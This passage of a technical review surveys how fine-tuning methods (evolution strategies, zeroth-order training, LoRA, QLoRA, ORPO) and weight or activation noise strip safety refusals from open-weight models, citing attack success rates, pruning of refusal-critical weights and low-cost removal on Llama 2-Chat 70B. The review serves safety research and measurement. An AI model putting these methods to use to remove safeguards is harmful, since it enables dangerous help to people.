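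| Missing names in news texts (ReCoRD) | 81.6 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 74.1 |
| Answers from a passage (SQuAD) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 85.1 | 84.9 |
| Average of 11 tasks | 53.4 | 68.8 | 71.5 | 72.5 |

The averages make the zeroth-order methods look slightly better than they are relative to ordinary fine-tuning. On two tasks, including ReCoRD, ordinary fine-tuning left the model worse than no tuning, which suggests its settings were poorly chosen. Without those two tasks, the averages are 65.2 for MeZO, 68.0 for RoZO and 71.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. The methods score about the same on sentiment, but on word meaning even RoZO scores nearly 9 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who only needs a simple change in behaviour may lose very little by fine-tuning without backpropagation.

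Quantised models raise a separate difficulty, which Malladi and colleagues left to later work. Rounding back to 4 bits would erase most of the tiny random changes, as it does with a small LoRA update, so the two losses would be almost the same and the slope would contain very little information. The obvious solution is to freeze the 4-bit weights and perturb a small set of 16-bit numbers instead, such as LoRA matrices. Both losses then come from the same rounded model, so the rounding error doesn't spoil the comparison. *FZOO* and MeZO both work with add-ons of this kind.

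For a model with 8 billion parameters, 80 million LoRA parameters would add only 0.16 GB to the 4-bit weights, so training would need little more memory than running the quantised model. Training fewer parameters also makes the random direction z align better with the gradient. The typical cosine between them is about 0.0001 with 80 million parameters, ten times larger than with 8 billion. These estimates are based on the sizes of the model and the LoRA parameters, and they don't measure how accurate the tuned model would be.

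### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies test many random directions before each update, and they work with cruder scores. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used a simple version to tune every weight of models with up to 14 billion parameters. In each iteration, the program makes N perturbed copies of the model by adding random noise to the weights. Every copy answers the same training questions, and a scoring rule gives it a reward, for example for the share of correct answers. The program then rescales the rewards so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, and updates the weights:

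θ_new = θ + (η/N) · (s₁z₁ + s₂z₂ + … + s_N z_N)

where zₙ is the noise in copy n and sₙ is its rescaled reward. Copies that did better than average pull the weights towards their noise, and copies that did worse push them away.

In the two-weight example, let the reward be minus the loss, and let four copies use the noise directions (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), each multiplied by 0.01. Their losses are 5.1005, 4.9405, 4.9005 and 5.0605. After rescaling, their rewards are about −1.21, 0.73, 1.21 and −0.73. Averaging the four directions, weighted by these rewards, gives (−0.24, −0.97), which has a length of 1 and points exactly opposite to the true gradient (2, 8). Four copies are enough for two weights. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies for billions of weights, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more for models with a few million.

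They don't know for certain why 30 copies are enough, but suggest that fine-tuning a language model may involve only a small number of dimensions. The argument for MeZO is similar and has the same limitation. For a loss with a constant slope, Hoy and colleagues derived the share of an update's squared length that lies along the gradient. With 30 copies and 4 billion weights, that share is less than one part in 100 million, even under the best conditions.

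Evolution strategies save memory the same way MeZO does. The program stores seeds, perturbs the weights in place one layer at a time, and subtracts the noise afterwards, so beyond the model itself it needs temporary space for only one layer. Several computers can share the work by exchanging only seeds and rewards. Evolution strategies also need no target text, only a score for whatever the model writes, whereas ordinary fine-tuning and the usual form of MeZO measure the probability the model assigns to a given answer.

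Evolution strategies require generating a great deal of text. In their main experiments, Hoy and colleagues ran 30 copies of the model on 200 questions in each of 100 iterations, generating 600,000 answers per task. The gradient-based method they used for comparison generated 32,000.

### Better or worse than reinforcement learning?

That method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. It has the model write several answers to each question, scores them, and uses backpropagation to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. GRPO is a natural comparison for evolution strategies because both learn from the same kind of score.

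Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies outperformed several versions of reinforcement learning, including GRPO, on all seven models they tested on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Evolution strategies raised Llama-3.1-8B from 8.1% to 61.2% correct, while the best reinforcement learning method reached 51.3%. The researchers searched for good settings separately for each reinforcement learning run but used the same settings for every evolution strategies run. The two approaches were closer on mathematics. Evolution strategies raised the share of correct answers on one standard test from 53.0% to between 76.6% and 80.6%, and models from three reinforcement learning projects scored between 78.0% and 80.6%.

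Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, using the same implementation of evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. They tested two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by no more than 3 or 4 points. The exception was school mathematics with the Llama model, where evolution strategies scored 55.2% and GRPO scored 53.8%.

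Both groups tested the same two models on Countdown, so readers can see where they disagree. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, with each group's best reinforcement learning result.

| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.9 |
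| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

For the Llama model, the two groups report similar scores for evolution strategies but differ by more than 20 points on reinforcement learning, so the quality of the GRPO runs probably explains much of the dispute. Abdi and colleagues say that differences in GRPO implementations, settings and evaluation may be causes. Hoy and colleagues, with slightly larger models, got results in between. On Qwen3-4B, evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four tasks after 300 iterations and on three of them after 100. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* argues that the method is a distinct way to train reasoning, with broader coverage than GRPO, rather than a weaker substitute that saves memory. For removing safety training, it is enough that evolution strategies can change a model's behaviour about as effectively as a gradient-based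 method can.

When Qiu and colleagues rewarded models for short answers, those trained with GRPO sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols, unless the training included a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies didn't do this, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues infer that models tuned with evolution strategies are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. The inference is weak, because the experiment didn't measure refusals, and exploiting a badly chosen reward is a different failure from forgetting how to refuse.

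### Where the weights end up

To test directly for forgetting, Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and measured its score on HellaSwag during training. HellaSwag is a test in which a model chooses the most plausible ending for a short description of an everyday situation. With evolution strategies, performance on Countdown had almost stopped improving after about 200 iterations, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

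After 500 iterations, evolution strategies had changed the weights about 1,000 times as much as GRPO in total, measured by the Frobenius norm. GRPO had left about 95% of the weights within a millionth of their original values. Evolution strategies had moved almost all of them further than that, except in the normalisation layers, which contain very few weights. Abdi and colleagues conclude that the large, dense change causes the forgetting, but they observed the two together in one model with one older task, which isn't enough to establish the cause.

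Hoy and colleagues better explain where the large change comes from. They trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in a row and compared the result with the original model. After the last task, the two methods had changed the model as follows:

| Measure | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Total size of the change | 173.00 | 1.84 |
| Weights within 0.00001 of their original value | 2.1% | 87.7% |
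| Average stable rank of the change to a matrix | 1,078 | 103 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), change in points | −3.7 | +0.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval), change in points | +2.2 | −1.3 |

They explain the large change as a random walk. In a direction that doesn't affect the reward, nothing tells the program whether to go forwards or back, so every update adds a small random movement and nothing ever takes it away. If T is the number of updates and d the number of weights, the expected squared distance from the original model is

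η² · T · d / N

In this formula, the distance depends only on the step size, the length of the run, the size of the model and the number of copies, not on the reward. For the paper's settings and 4 billion weights, the formula gives a distance of about 87 after the first 100 updates, and the measured distance was 87.28. Because the squared distance grows in proportion to the number of updates, four times as many updates should double the distance to about 175, and the table shows 173.00.

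Almost all of the change is therefore drift, and only a tiny part of it improves the model's performance on the task. GRPO has no comparable drift because its gradient is close to zero in directions that don't affect performance. The weight changes from the two methods were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of roughly 0.0001, even though the two models had learned the same tasks about equally well. When Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the two models in various proportions, the mixtures generally performed about as well as either model. The drift had evidently moved the weights a long way with little effect on performance.

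The formula helps explain why the ratio was about 1,000 in one study and about 100 in the other. Abdi and colleagues compared the models after 500 iterations, while Hoy and colleagues used 100 per task, and the size of the GRPO change depends on its own settings. The formula also implies that the drift can be partly controlled, since using four times as many copies would halve the distance but take four times as much computation. MeZO should drift similarly because it also moves along random directions, but the distance depends on its step size and the slopes it measures.

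The size of the drift alone is a poor guide to how much harm it does. After the first of the four tasks, evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO, yet both models scored 77.0% on MMLU, half a point below the original model. The scores diverged only with further training. When Hoy and colleagues ran evolution strategies for 300 iterations per task instead of 100, performance on the earlier tasks fell sharply. They suggest that a model's weights can move some distance at random without much harm, but that beyond that distance its general abilities start to decline, whatever the training task.

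GRPO also causes unusually little forgetting, which Hoy and colleagues cite work attributing to its training on answers that the model wrote itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples doesn't have that advantage, and Qi and colleagues used it to remove refusals with ten examples. A method that causes more forgetting than GRPO may therefore still cause less than ordinary fine-tuning, but neither study compared the two.

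Both studies used small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters in one and 3 to 4 billion in the other, and neither tested refusals. Forgetting on HellaSwag or MMLU can't replace such a test, because drift does not weaken everything a model has learned equally. Qwen3-4B lost 3.7 points of general knowledge but became better at following instructions in the same run.

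## How little must change before a model stops refusing?

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to remove many of Llama-2-7b-Chat's refusals, while Qwen3-4B lost little of its general knowledge after a long and mostly random drift of its weights. Researchers have proposed three explanations for why refusals are so easy to remove: they may depend on a small share of the weights, they may depend on the first few words of the answer, or they may require the weights to stay inside a narrow region. All three could be true at once, but they predict different effects from random weight changes, and gradient-free fine-tuning makes many such changes.

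### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama 2 chat models for weights that refusals need and other abilities don't. The two overlap a good deal, since a model has to make sense of a request before it can decline it. For each weight w, they estimated how much the loss L would change if they set that weight to zero. One of their estimates was

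|w · ∂L/∂w|

which is the size of the weight multiplied by the slope of the loss along it. They scored every weight on refusals of harmful requests and again on ordinary instructions, then picked out the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

These weights made up about 3% of the model. Setting them to zero raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests fell only slightly. Removing about 2.5% of the directions in the weight matrices, or roughly 100 in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, had a similar effect.

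Other work from the same year needed an even smaller edit. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues made refusals collapse without reducing general ability (cited in Shahani and Scheutz, 2025, *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*).

Wei and colleagues tried to protect a model by freezing the weights that matter most for refusals, but this helped only against minor changes to the model. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. Removing the 3% of weights is enough to stop a model refusing, but fine-tuning can get the same result without changing them.

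This explanation accounts well for the success of targeted edits but gives no reason to expect much from random ones. Noise spread evenly over all the weights puts only about 3% of its squared size on the weights that Wei and colleagues isolated, and the rest on weights with other functions.

### The first words of the answer

Each token in an answer depends on the ones before it, so the probability of an answer y to a request x is a product:

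p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

An answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens with agreement usually continues with help. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, and after any other opening it gives a harmful answer 90% of the time. It then gives harmful answers to 0.9% of requests. If fine-tuning lowers the share of refusal openings to 10%, the share of requests that get harmful answers rises to 81%, even though the model continues each kind of opening the same way as before.

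Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response. Wei and colleagues similarly observed that the opening strongly influences what follows, so they prepared one version of their safety data with complete refusals and another with only the opening judgement.

If the argument is right, it helps explain why ten examples can be enough, since they mainly have to teach the model to begin its responses differently. It may also explain some of the damage from harmless data, because ordinary instruction datasets contain few refusals and training on them makes other openings more likely.

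Changing how a response opens doesn't always produce a harmful answer, though. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tuned four small models on several harmless tasks, including multiple-choice science questions answered with a single letter. After this training, some models also responded to harmful requests with a single letter, so they no longer refused but didn't help either.

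### A narrow region of weight space

If each possible setting of the weights is a point, and the loss on refusals is the height of the ground there, safety training brings the model down into a valley. The valley may be wide, so that the model still refuses after a considerable move, or so narrow that a small move in many directions takes it up the side. *Aligned but Fragile*, by Liu and colleagues, measures this with a robustness gap:

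gap = average of L(θ + ρv) − L(θ)

Here L is the loss on safety data, θ the list of weights, v a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and ρ the size of the noise. A large gap means that random noise quickly makes refusals less likely. At a smooth minimum of L, the gap for small noise is approximately ½ρ² · tr H, where tr H is the same total curvature that limits the step size in zeroth-order training. Liu and colleagues try to reduce the gap with a short stage of zeroth-order safety training.

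They also compared this explanation with the one based on a few important weights. They ranked the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by the two importance scores that Wei and colleagues had used, and by how much noise and rounding in each layer raised the loss on safety data. One importance score selected layers 13 to 16 and the other selected layers 28 to 31. The sensitivity test selected layers 12, 24, 29 and 31. These results only partly overlap, so the weights that contribute most to refusals aren't necessarily the ones where a disturbance does the most harm.

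A narrow valley also suggests that a longer fine-tuning run should do more damage, because it moves the weights further, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang, Ma and colleagues saw attack success rise steadily with training time. Vishnubhotla and colleagues generally saw harmfulness rise during the first two passes over the data and then fall, and their two models with 8 billion parameters ended up about as safe as they had started. They don't know why the refusals recovered, but the direction in which the weights move later in training evidently matters as well as the distance.

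### Random changes to the weights

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of random changes without any fine-tuning. They added Gaussian noise to every weight of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, or rounded the weights to 4 bits, and then tested the model on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests with its own classifier for judging responses.

They measured the general damage by average accuracy on 11 standard tasks and by perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it had to choose among 8 equally likely ones.

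| Change to Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Perplexity | Accuracy | HarmBench attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% |
| Weights at 4 bits | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% |
| Weights and activations at 4 bits | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% |

The strongest weight noise multiplied perplexity by 2.5 and lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points, but attack success rose by only 6 points. The model still declined most harmful requests.

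Rounding the weights weakened refusals more than random noise did and affected everything else less. Attack success nearly doubled, while perplexity rose by less than one. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but unlike random noise, the rounding error in each weight depends on the weight's value and the rounding scheme. The effect also depends on earlier safety training. After 100 more steps of ordinary safety training, rounding raised the attack success rate only from 6.7% to 9.0%. Tuning a 4-bit model with QLoRA starts from rounded weights, so a fair test compares the tuned model with the rounded one, not the original.

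The refusal rate of a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, changed only slightly with weight noise or 4-bit weights. The rate started at 29.7%. Weight noise raised it to 31.4% at most, and the strongest noise lowered it to 24.9% while raising perplexity from 7.6 to 22.1. With 4-bit weights, the rate was 27.7%.

The size of the weight noise is uncertain. Liu and colleagues call it absolute and give σ without a unit, but σ can't be 1 or 2 on the scale of the weights, because noise that large would destroy a model. The GPT-3 matrix that Hu and colleagues measured has 12,288 rows and columns and a norm of 61.95, so a typical weight in it is about 0.005. A σ of 1 would be about 200 times as large.

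The unit of σ may not even be the same throughout the paper. Two versions of Qwen2-7B had the same perplexity before noise was added, but at σ = 2 one reached 22.5 and the other 12.4. The σ values are enough to rank the tests in the table above, but not to compare this noise with the drift from evolution strategies. In the run by Hoy and colleagues, that drift was about 0.003 per weight, a total distance of 173 spread over 4 billion weights.

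### Noise in the activations

Noise in the weights affects a model through its activations. If W is a weight matrix and E is a matrix of random numbers, the noisy matrix W + E turns an input x into Wx + Ex, the usual output plus an error. E stays the same for every token. Researchers can also add noise directly to the activations, with new random numbers each time, and this has had much larger effects in some models.

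Shahani and Scheutz added Gaussian noise to the activations in every layer of several open-weight models, repeated each test with 12 random seeds, and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 2% to 32% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 1% to 31% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 2% to 16% for Gemma-2 27B. It rose only about 5 points for Yi 1.5 6B, which already answered 30% of the requests.

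They searched separately for each model to find a range of noise that changed the score but left the text readable. The results therefore show that such a range exists, but not how an arbitrary amount of noise would affect a model. The noise levels also can't be compared between models, because they weren't scaled to the normal size of each model's activations. Gemma-2 27B needed noise more than 100 times as large as the Llama models did. Liu and colleagues did scale the noise, and found that on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, noise equal to 10% of the activations' standard deviation raised HarmBench attack success to 25.7%, with perplexity at 15.9 and accuracy down to 56.9%.

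Shahani and Scheutz conclude that noise weakens refusals while leaving step-by-step reasoning largely intact, but in their tests, accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell before refusals did. A reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B solved 4 of 15 competition problems without noise, an average of 1.8 at a noise level of 0.007, and 1.4 at 0.009. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 1% of requests without noise, 1.8% at 0.007, and about 22% at 0.009. The form of the reasoning may have survived even though accuracy fell. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained differently and the mathematics answers were very long, which gave noise more opportunities to cause a mistake.

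Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, present stronger evidence that a model can stop refusing before it stops being useful. They studied methods that speed up a model by computing its activations less precisely, and imitated the resulting errors by adding random noise to the activations of ten models. As the noise grew, attack success rose to a peak, then fell as the output turned into repeated words or symbols. At the peak, attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had risen from 0.2% to 69.2%. They describe the effect on its usefulness as almost nil, which is hard to accept because its perplexity had risen from 8.05 to 14.79. Llama-2-7B-Chat is a better example, because its attack success rose from 1.3% to 56.7% while its perplexity rose only from 7.84 to 7.91.

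Setting the smallest activations to zero, one of the speed-up methods, had a similar effect without any added noise. With half of the activations at zero, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an attack success rate of 57.1% and a perplexity of 8.57. At 90%, perplexity passed 200 and attack success fell to almost zero.

Errors in the first four to seven layers caused most of the damage to refusal. Zhang and colleagues found a possible reason in Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the first layer, harmful requests normally produce activations that resemble one another and differ from those for harmless requests. The noise scattered them and mixed the two groups, leaving later layers with less information for identifying harmful requests. Early errors also pass through every later layer, so they would probably damage any ability more than late errors would.

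These rates are much higher than those Liu and colleagues reported. The two groups used different test requests, added the noise at different points in the network, and mostly tested different models. Zhang and colleagues also reported the noise level that gave the highest attack success for each model.

Results for Qwen2.5 conflict. Shahani and Scheutz found no noise level at which the 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers. It went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent text or no output. They suggest that reinforcement learning had built its refusals in more deeply. However, Zhang and colleagues raised the attack success rate on the 32-billion-parameter version from 0 to 37.5%, with almost no change in perplexity. The training method may still help, but it doesn't protect every Qwen2.5 model from noise.

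### Lost refusals or a damaged model

A model has lost its refusals if it gives coherent, relevant answers to harmful requests and keeps its other abilities. A model that has lost abilities in general may fail to refuse because it can no longer write a refusal, but then it can't give much harmful help either. Many models fall between these two cases, and an attack success rate alone doesn't show how much general ability they have lost.

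Liu and colleagues scored the same answers in three ways, and the results show how badly the measures can disagree. The HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3 both classify answers as harmful or not. The third method searches the start of each answer for common refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a success for the attacker.

| Model and change | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
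|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, weights at 4 bits | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, strongest weight noise | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, strongest activation noise | 22.3 | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2-7B, none | 7.6 | 29.7% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2-7B, weights and activations at 4 bits | 3,232 | 0.0% | 72.3% | 100.0% |

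The model in the last row has a perplexity of 3,232, so it can barely predict text. Depending on the judging method, it can appear perfectly safe, mostly unsafe or completely unsafe. The three methods agree fairly well while the model writes normally, but they agree less as it deteriorates. For Llama-3-8B with the strongest activation noise, most of the apparent loss of refusals depends on the choice of judge.

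Counting refusal phrases can overstate how often an attack succeeds. Zhang and colleagues point out that this method counts a response as a successful attack even if it is a row of symbols or a refusal in unusual words, such as a remark that the request seems illegal. Wei and colleagues got their figure of over 90% from a phrase count on 100 requests. Their model kept most of its general ability, so it wasn't broken like Qwen2-7B, but the figure measures missing refusals more directly than harmful help.

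Classifiers make other mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier could label an answer harmful because it opened with a promise to help, even if it then advised against the crime. They trained the classifier further on 120 answers they had labelled by hand. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 called many of the meaningless one-letter answers unsafe. It rated 27.0% of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers as harmful before training on the multiple-choice science questions and 48.7% after, but much of the increase reflected a loss of ability rather than safety.

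A model can also comply with a harmful request without producing harmful text. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe a tuned Llama model that complied with a request for hate speech but wrote an essentially harmless text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied more often as training went on, but Llama Guard 3 rated its answers less harmful. Results also depend on which requests are tested. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters, tuned on school mathematics, looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

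A safety score therefore needs a capability score beside it, but accuracy on the training task can hide damage to the model. The Qwen model that gave one-letter answers had improved from 78.2% to 86.9% on the science questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the model's own answers to the safety questions, which they measured with a second language model. This catches most nonsense but may miss a repeated phrase, which can be easy to predict. A test of general knowledge, like the one behind TamperBench's limit on lost accuracy, shows whether the model still has enough knowledge to give useful answers.

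### Differences due to chance

Small differences between attack success rates may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues' HarmBench rates are consistent with a test of 300 requests, on which the original Llama-3-8B would have given 32 harmful answers and the version with the weakest weight noise 44. If the two tests were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 percentage points. The 4-point increase could therefore easily be chance, while the 10.3-point increase from 4-bit rounding is unlikely to be. Both versions answered the same requests, so the true standard error is probably somewhat smaller.

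Fine-tuning results also vary with the random seed. Fraser and colleagues tuned two small models on two harmless datasets and repeated each run with five seeds. With the same data and settings, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Repeated tests of a single tuned model also gave different scores, because its output was partly random. One run of each method is therefore not enough to establish that a method with a score of 78% does more damage than one with 73%.

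### Random and directed change

Curvature explains why direction matters so much. In the earlier example, the model has two weights and the loss L = a² + 4b², which is lowest when both weights are zero. From that point, moving a distance of 1 along b raises the loss by 4, while moving the same distance in a random direction raises it by 2.5 on average. If the model also had 8 billion weights that don't affect the loss, the move along b would still raise it by 4, but a random move would raise it by only about 0.0000000006 on average. A random move would have to be about 80,000 times as long to raise the loss as much as the move along b.

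No weight in a real model is completely irrelevant, so a random move that long would damage many other things. Liu and colleagues saw roughly this in their tests. Their strongest weight noise raised attack success, by the phrase count, from 13.3% to 28.3% and lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points. Wei and colleagues, using the same kind of count, raised attack success from 0 to over 90% with little loss of ability. The models and requests differ, but the gap is very large. Unlike random noise, the changes Wei and colleagues found affect refusals and mostly leave other abilities alone, which is why their method worked.

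The results for activations weaken this contrast. With random noise in its activations, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered more than half of the harmful requests, and its perplexity barely changed. Zhang and colleagues used the attack success rate to choose the amount of noise, but they did not choose its direction. A model may therefore have points where almost any disturbance affects refusals before other behavior. The experiments described here have not shown the same for noise spread over the weights.

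Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers in both harmless datasets with answers the Llama model had written itself, then fine-tuned the model on them. The questions and the training method stayed the same, but the model lost far fewer refusals, and after one pass over one of the datasets it had become slightly safer. They conclude that the damage comes from new content rather than from fine-tuning itself. But the model also has less to learn from its own answers, so its weights may have changed less. Fraser and colleagues don't report how much the weights changed.

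The evidence suggests a limit to how much random changes to the weights can reduce a model's refusals on their own. In these tests, noise or rounding could lower refusals on HarmBench by up to about 10 percentage points when only the weights changed. To get a model that answers nearly every harmful request and still works well, researchers had to use information about which changes affect refusals, either from scores for individual weights or from training examples.

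## Do LoRA and other low-memory methods remove refusals in practice?

LoRA, QLoRA and IA3 train a model to imitate the examples it is given, as ordinary fine-tuning does, and nothing in their design protects refusals. In 2023, researchers showed that LoRA could cheaply remove the refusals of a large open-weight model. Later studies have compared LoRA with other low-memory methods and with ordinary fine-tuning.

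### Llama 2 on one graphics card

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used LoRA over 8-bit quantised weights to train Llama 2-Chat 70B and its two smaller versions to answer harmful requests. They used one graphics card and spent less than $200, including renting the card and generating the training data. Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it, and Meta had invested heavily in the chat version's safety training.

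A model with 70 billion parameters takes an estimated 70 to 80 GB of memory at 8 bits per weight and at least 35 GB at 4 bits. Ordinary fine-tuning would need more than a terabyte.

The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95%) in a benchmark that Lermen and colleagues wrote. The tuned model refused 5 (0.6%). It also refused 5 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. The first benchmark also had 103 questions about copyright, which the training examples didn't cover. With these included, the tuned model refused only 1.9% of the questions, so it had also lost refusals that it wasn't trained to drop.

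With a simple prompt trick, the original models also complied with many of the AdvBench requests, but they still refused 35% to 55%. The tuned models with 7 and 70 billion parameters refused none when given the same trick. Tuning didn't reduce general ability. The largest model scored 63% on MMLU and 83% on HellaSwag, each one point higher than before.

Lermen and colleagues had a person read all 886 answers to their own benchmark to find refusals that an automatic search for common phrases had missed, so the refusal count is fairly reliable, but it doesn't measure how useful the answers were. They didn't compare quantised LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes every weight, so their results show that quantised LoRA is enough to remove refusals but not whether it does so better or worse.

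### Six methods on four models

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang and colleagues compared six fine-tuning methods on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3 teach a model to imitate given answers. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that gives a higher rank to the matrices where it helps most, while IA3 trains different parameters from LoRA. The other two methods, DPO and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), also train LoRA matrices, but they learn from pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. Unlike DPO, ORPO also trains the model to imitate the preferred answer.

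They tested the models on 1,900 harmful questions from four public benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama Guard each labeled every answer as safe or unsafe, and the majority label was used. On a sample of 200 answers, the majority label matched human labels 84% of the time. The table shows the percentage of answers labeled unsafe, with ordinary fine-tuning in the last row for comparison.

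| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GLM-4 9B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 53.1 | 24.8 | 2.2 | 28.8 |
| LoRA | 73.6 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 8.9 | 59.0 |
| QLoRA | 68.2 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 11.0 | 54.6 |
| AdaLoRA | 76.0 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 2.4 | 50.1 |
| IA3 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 33.8 | 2.1 | 36.0 |
| DPO | 41.5 | 59.6 | 42.7 | 22.6 | 41.6 |
| ORPO | 75.8 | 77.4 | 69.0 | 79.6 | 75.4 |
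| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.7 | 79.2 | 80.1 | 51.3 | 71.1 |

Some of the starting rates are high, so the increases are more informative than the final rates.

LoRA worked well on every model except Gemma 2. The other three started between 24.8% and 53.1% and ended within 5 points of one another, so a model's original safety was a poor predictor of how much would remain after fine-tuning. Just thirteen examples were enough for a large increase in all three models.

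QLoRA used the least memory of the six methods, and its rates on these three models were about 3 to 11 points below LoRA's. It raised the rate by 33 points on Llama 3.1 and by 39 on GLM-4. Most of that increase probably came from the training, because 4-bit rounding alone added only about 10 points in tests by Liu and colleagues.

IA3 had a much smaller effect, adding only 7 points on average, though Llama 3.1's rate rose by 17 points. Zhang and colleagues used default settings and didn't search for the best ones for each method. IA3 trains far fewer parameters than LoRA and may need different settings to have the same effect, so its low score doesn't prove that it can't remove refusals.

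### Why Gemma 2 held out

Gemma 2 kept nearly all its refusals under the four imitation methods, which raised its rate of unsafe answers to 11.0% at most. However, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate to 51.3%, and ORPO raised it to 79.6% while training less than 1% as many parameters. The number of trained parameters can't explain why Gemma 2 kept its refusals under LoRA, because ORPO trained LoRA matrices of the same rank.

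ORPO, which Zhang and colleagues call the most effective method, leads only when Gemma 2 is included. Without that model, ORPO averages 74.1%, behind LoRA at 75.7% and ordinary fine-tuning at 77.7%.

Zhang and colleagues examined the changes inside Gemma 2 with the logit lens, a technique that converts each layer's intermediate result into the words the model would be most likely to write if it stopped there. For one harmful question, the later layers of the original model pointed to words of apology, and they still did after LoRA. After DPO they pointed to words of hesitation, and after ORPO to words that belong in a harmful answer. This fits how the methods work, since DPO can make a refusal less likely without making any particular answer more likely, while ORPO does both. However, one question isn't much evidence, and the result doesn't explain why LoRA's imitation training worked on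 the other three models but failed on this one. The researchers suspect differences in the original safety data, which the developers haven't published.

A second set of harmful examples gave similar but lower results, averaging 44% across all methods and models instead of 52%. LoRA and QLoRA were almost tied at 48% and 47%, and ORPO was again the only method that overcame Gemma 2's refusals.

### The cost in general ability

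LoRA and QLoRA reduced general ability more than the other four methods. Zhang and colleagues tested four models on knowledge, school mathematics, reading and everyday physical reasoning. The models' average score was 74.7 before tuning, 68.5 after LoRA and 69.9 after QLoRA. Averages after the other methods ranged from 73.6 to 75.7.

Part of this loss came from formatting errors. Llama 3.1's accuracy on yes/no questions about a text fell from 85.2% to 66.1% after LoRA, largely because 21.6% of its answers were not in the required format. Its score on MMLU, which tests knowledge, fell less, from 67.4% to 62.7%. The format would matter little to a user asking questions in ordinary words, so the tuned model was probably more useful than its average score suggests.

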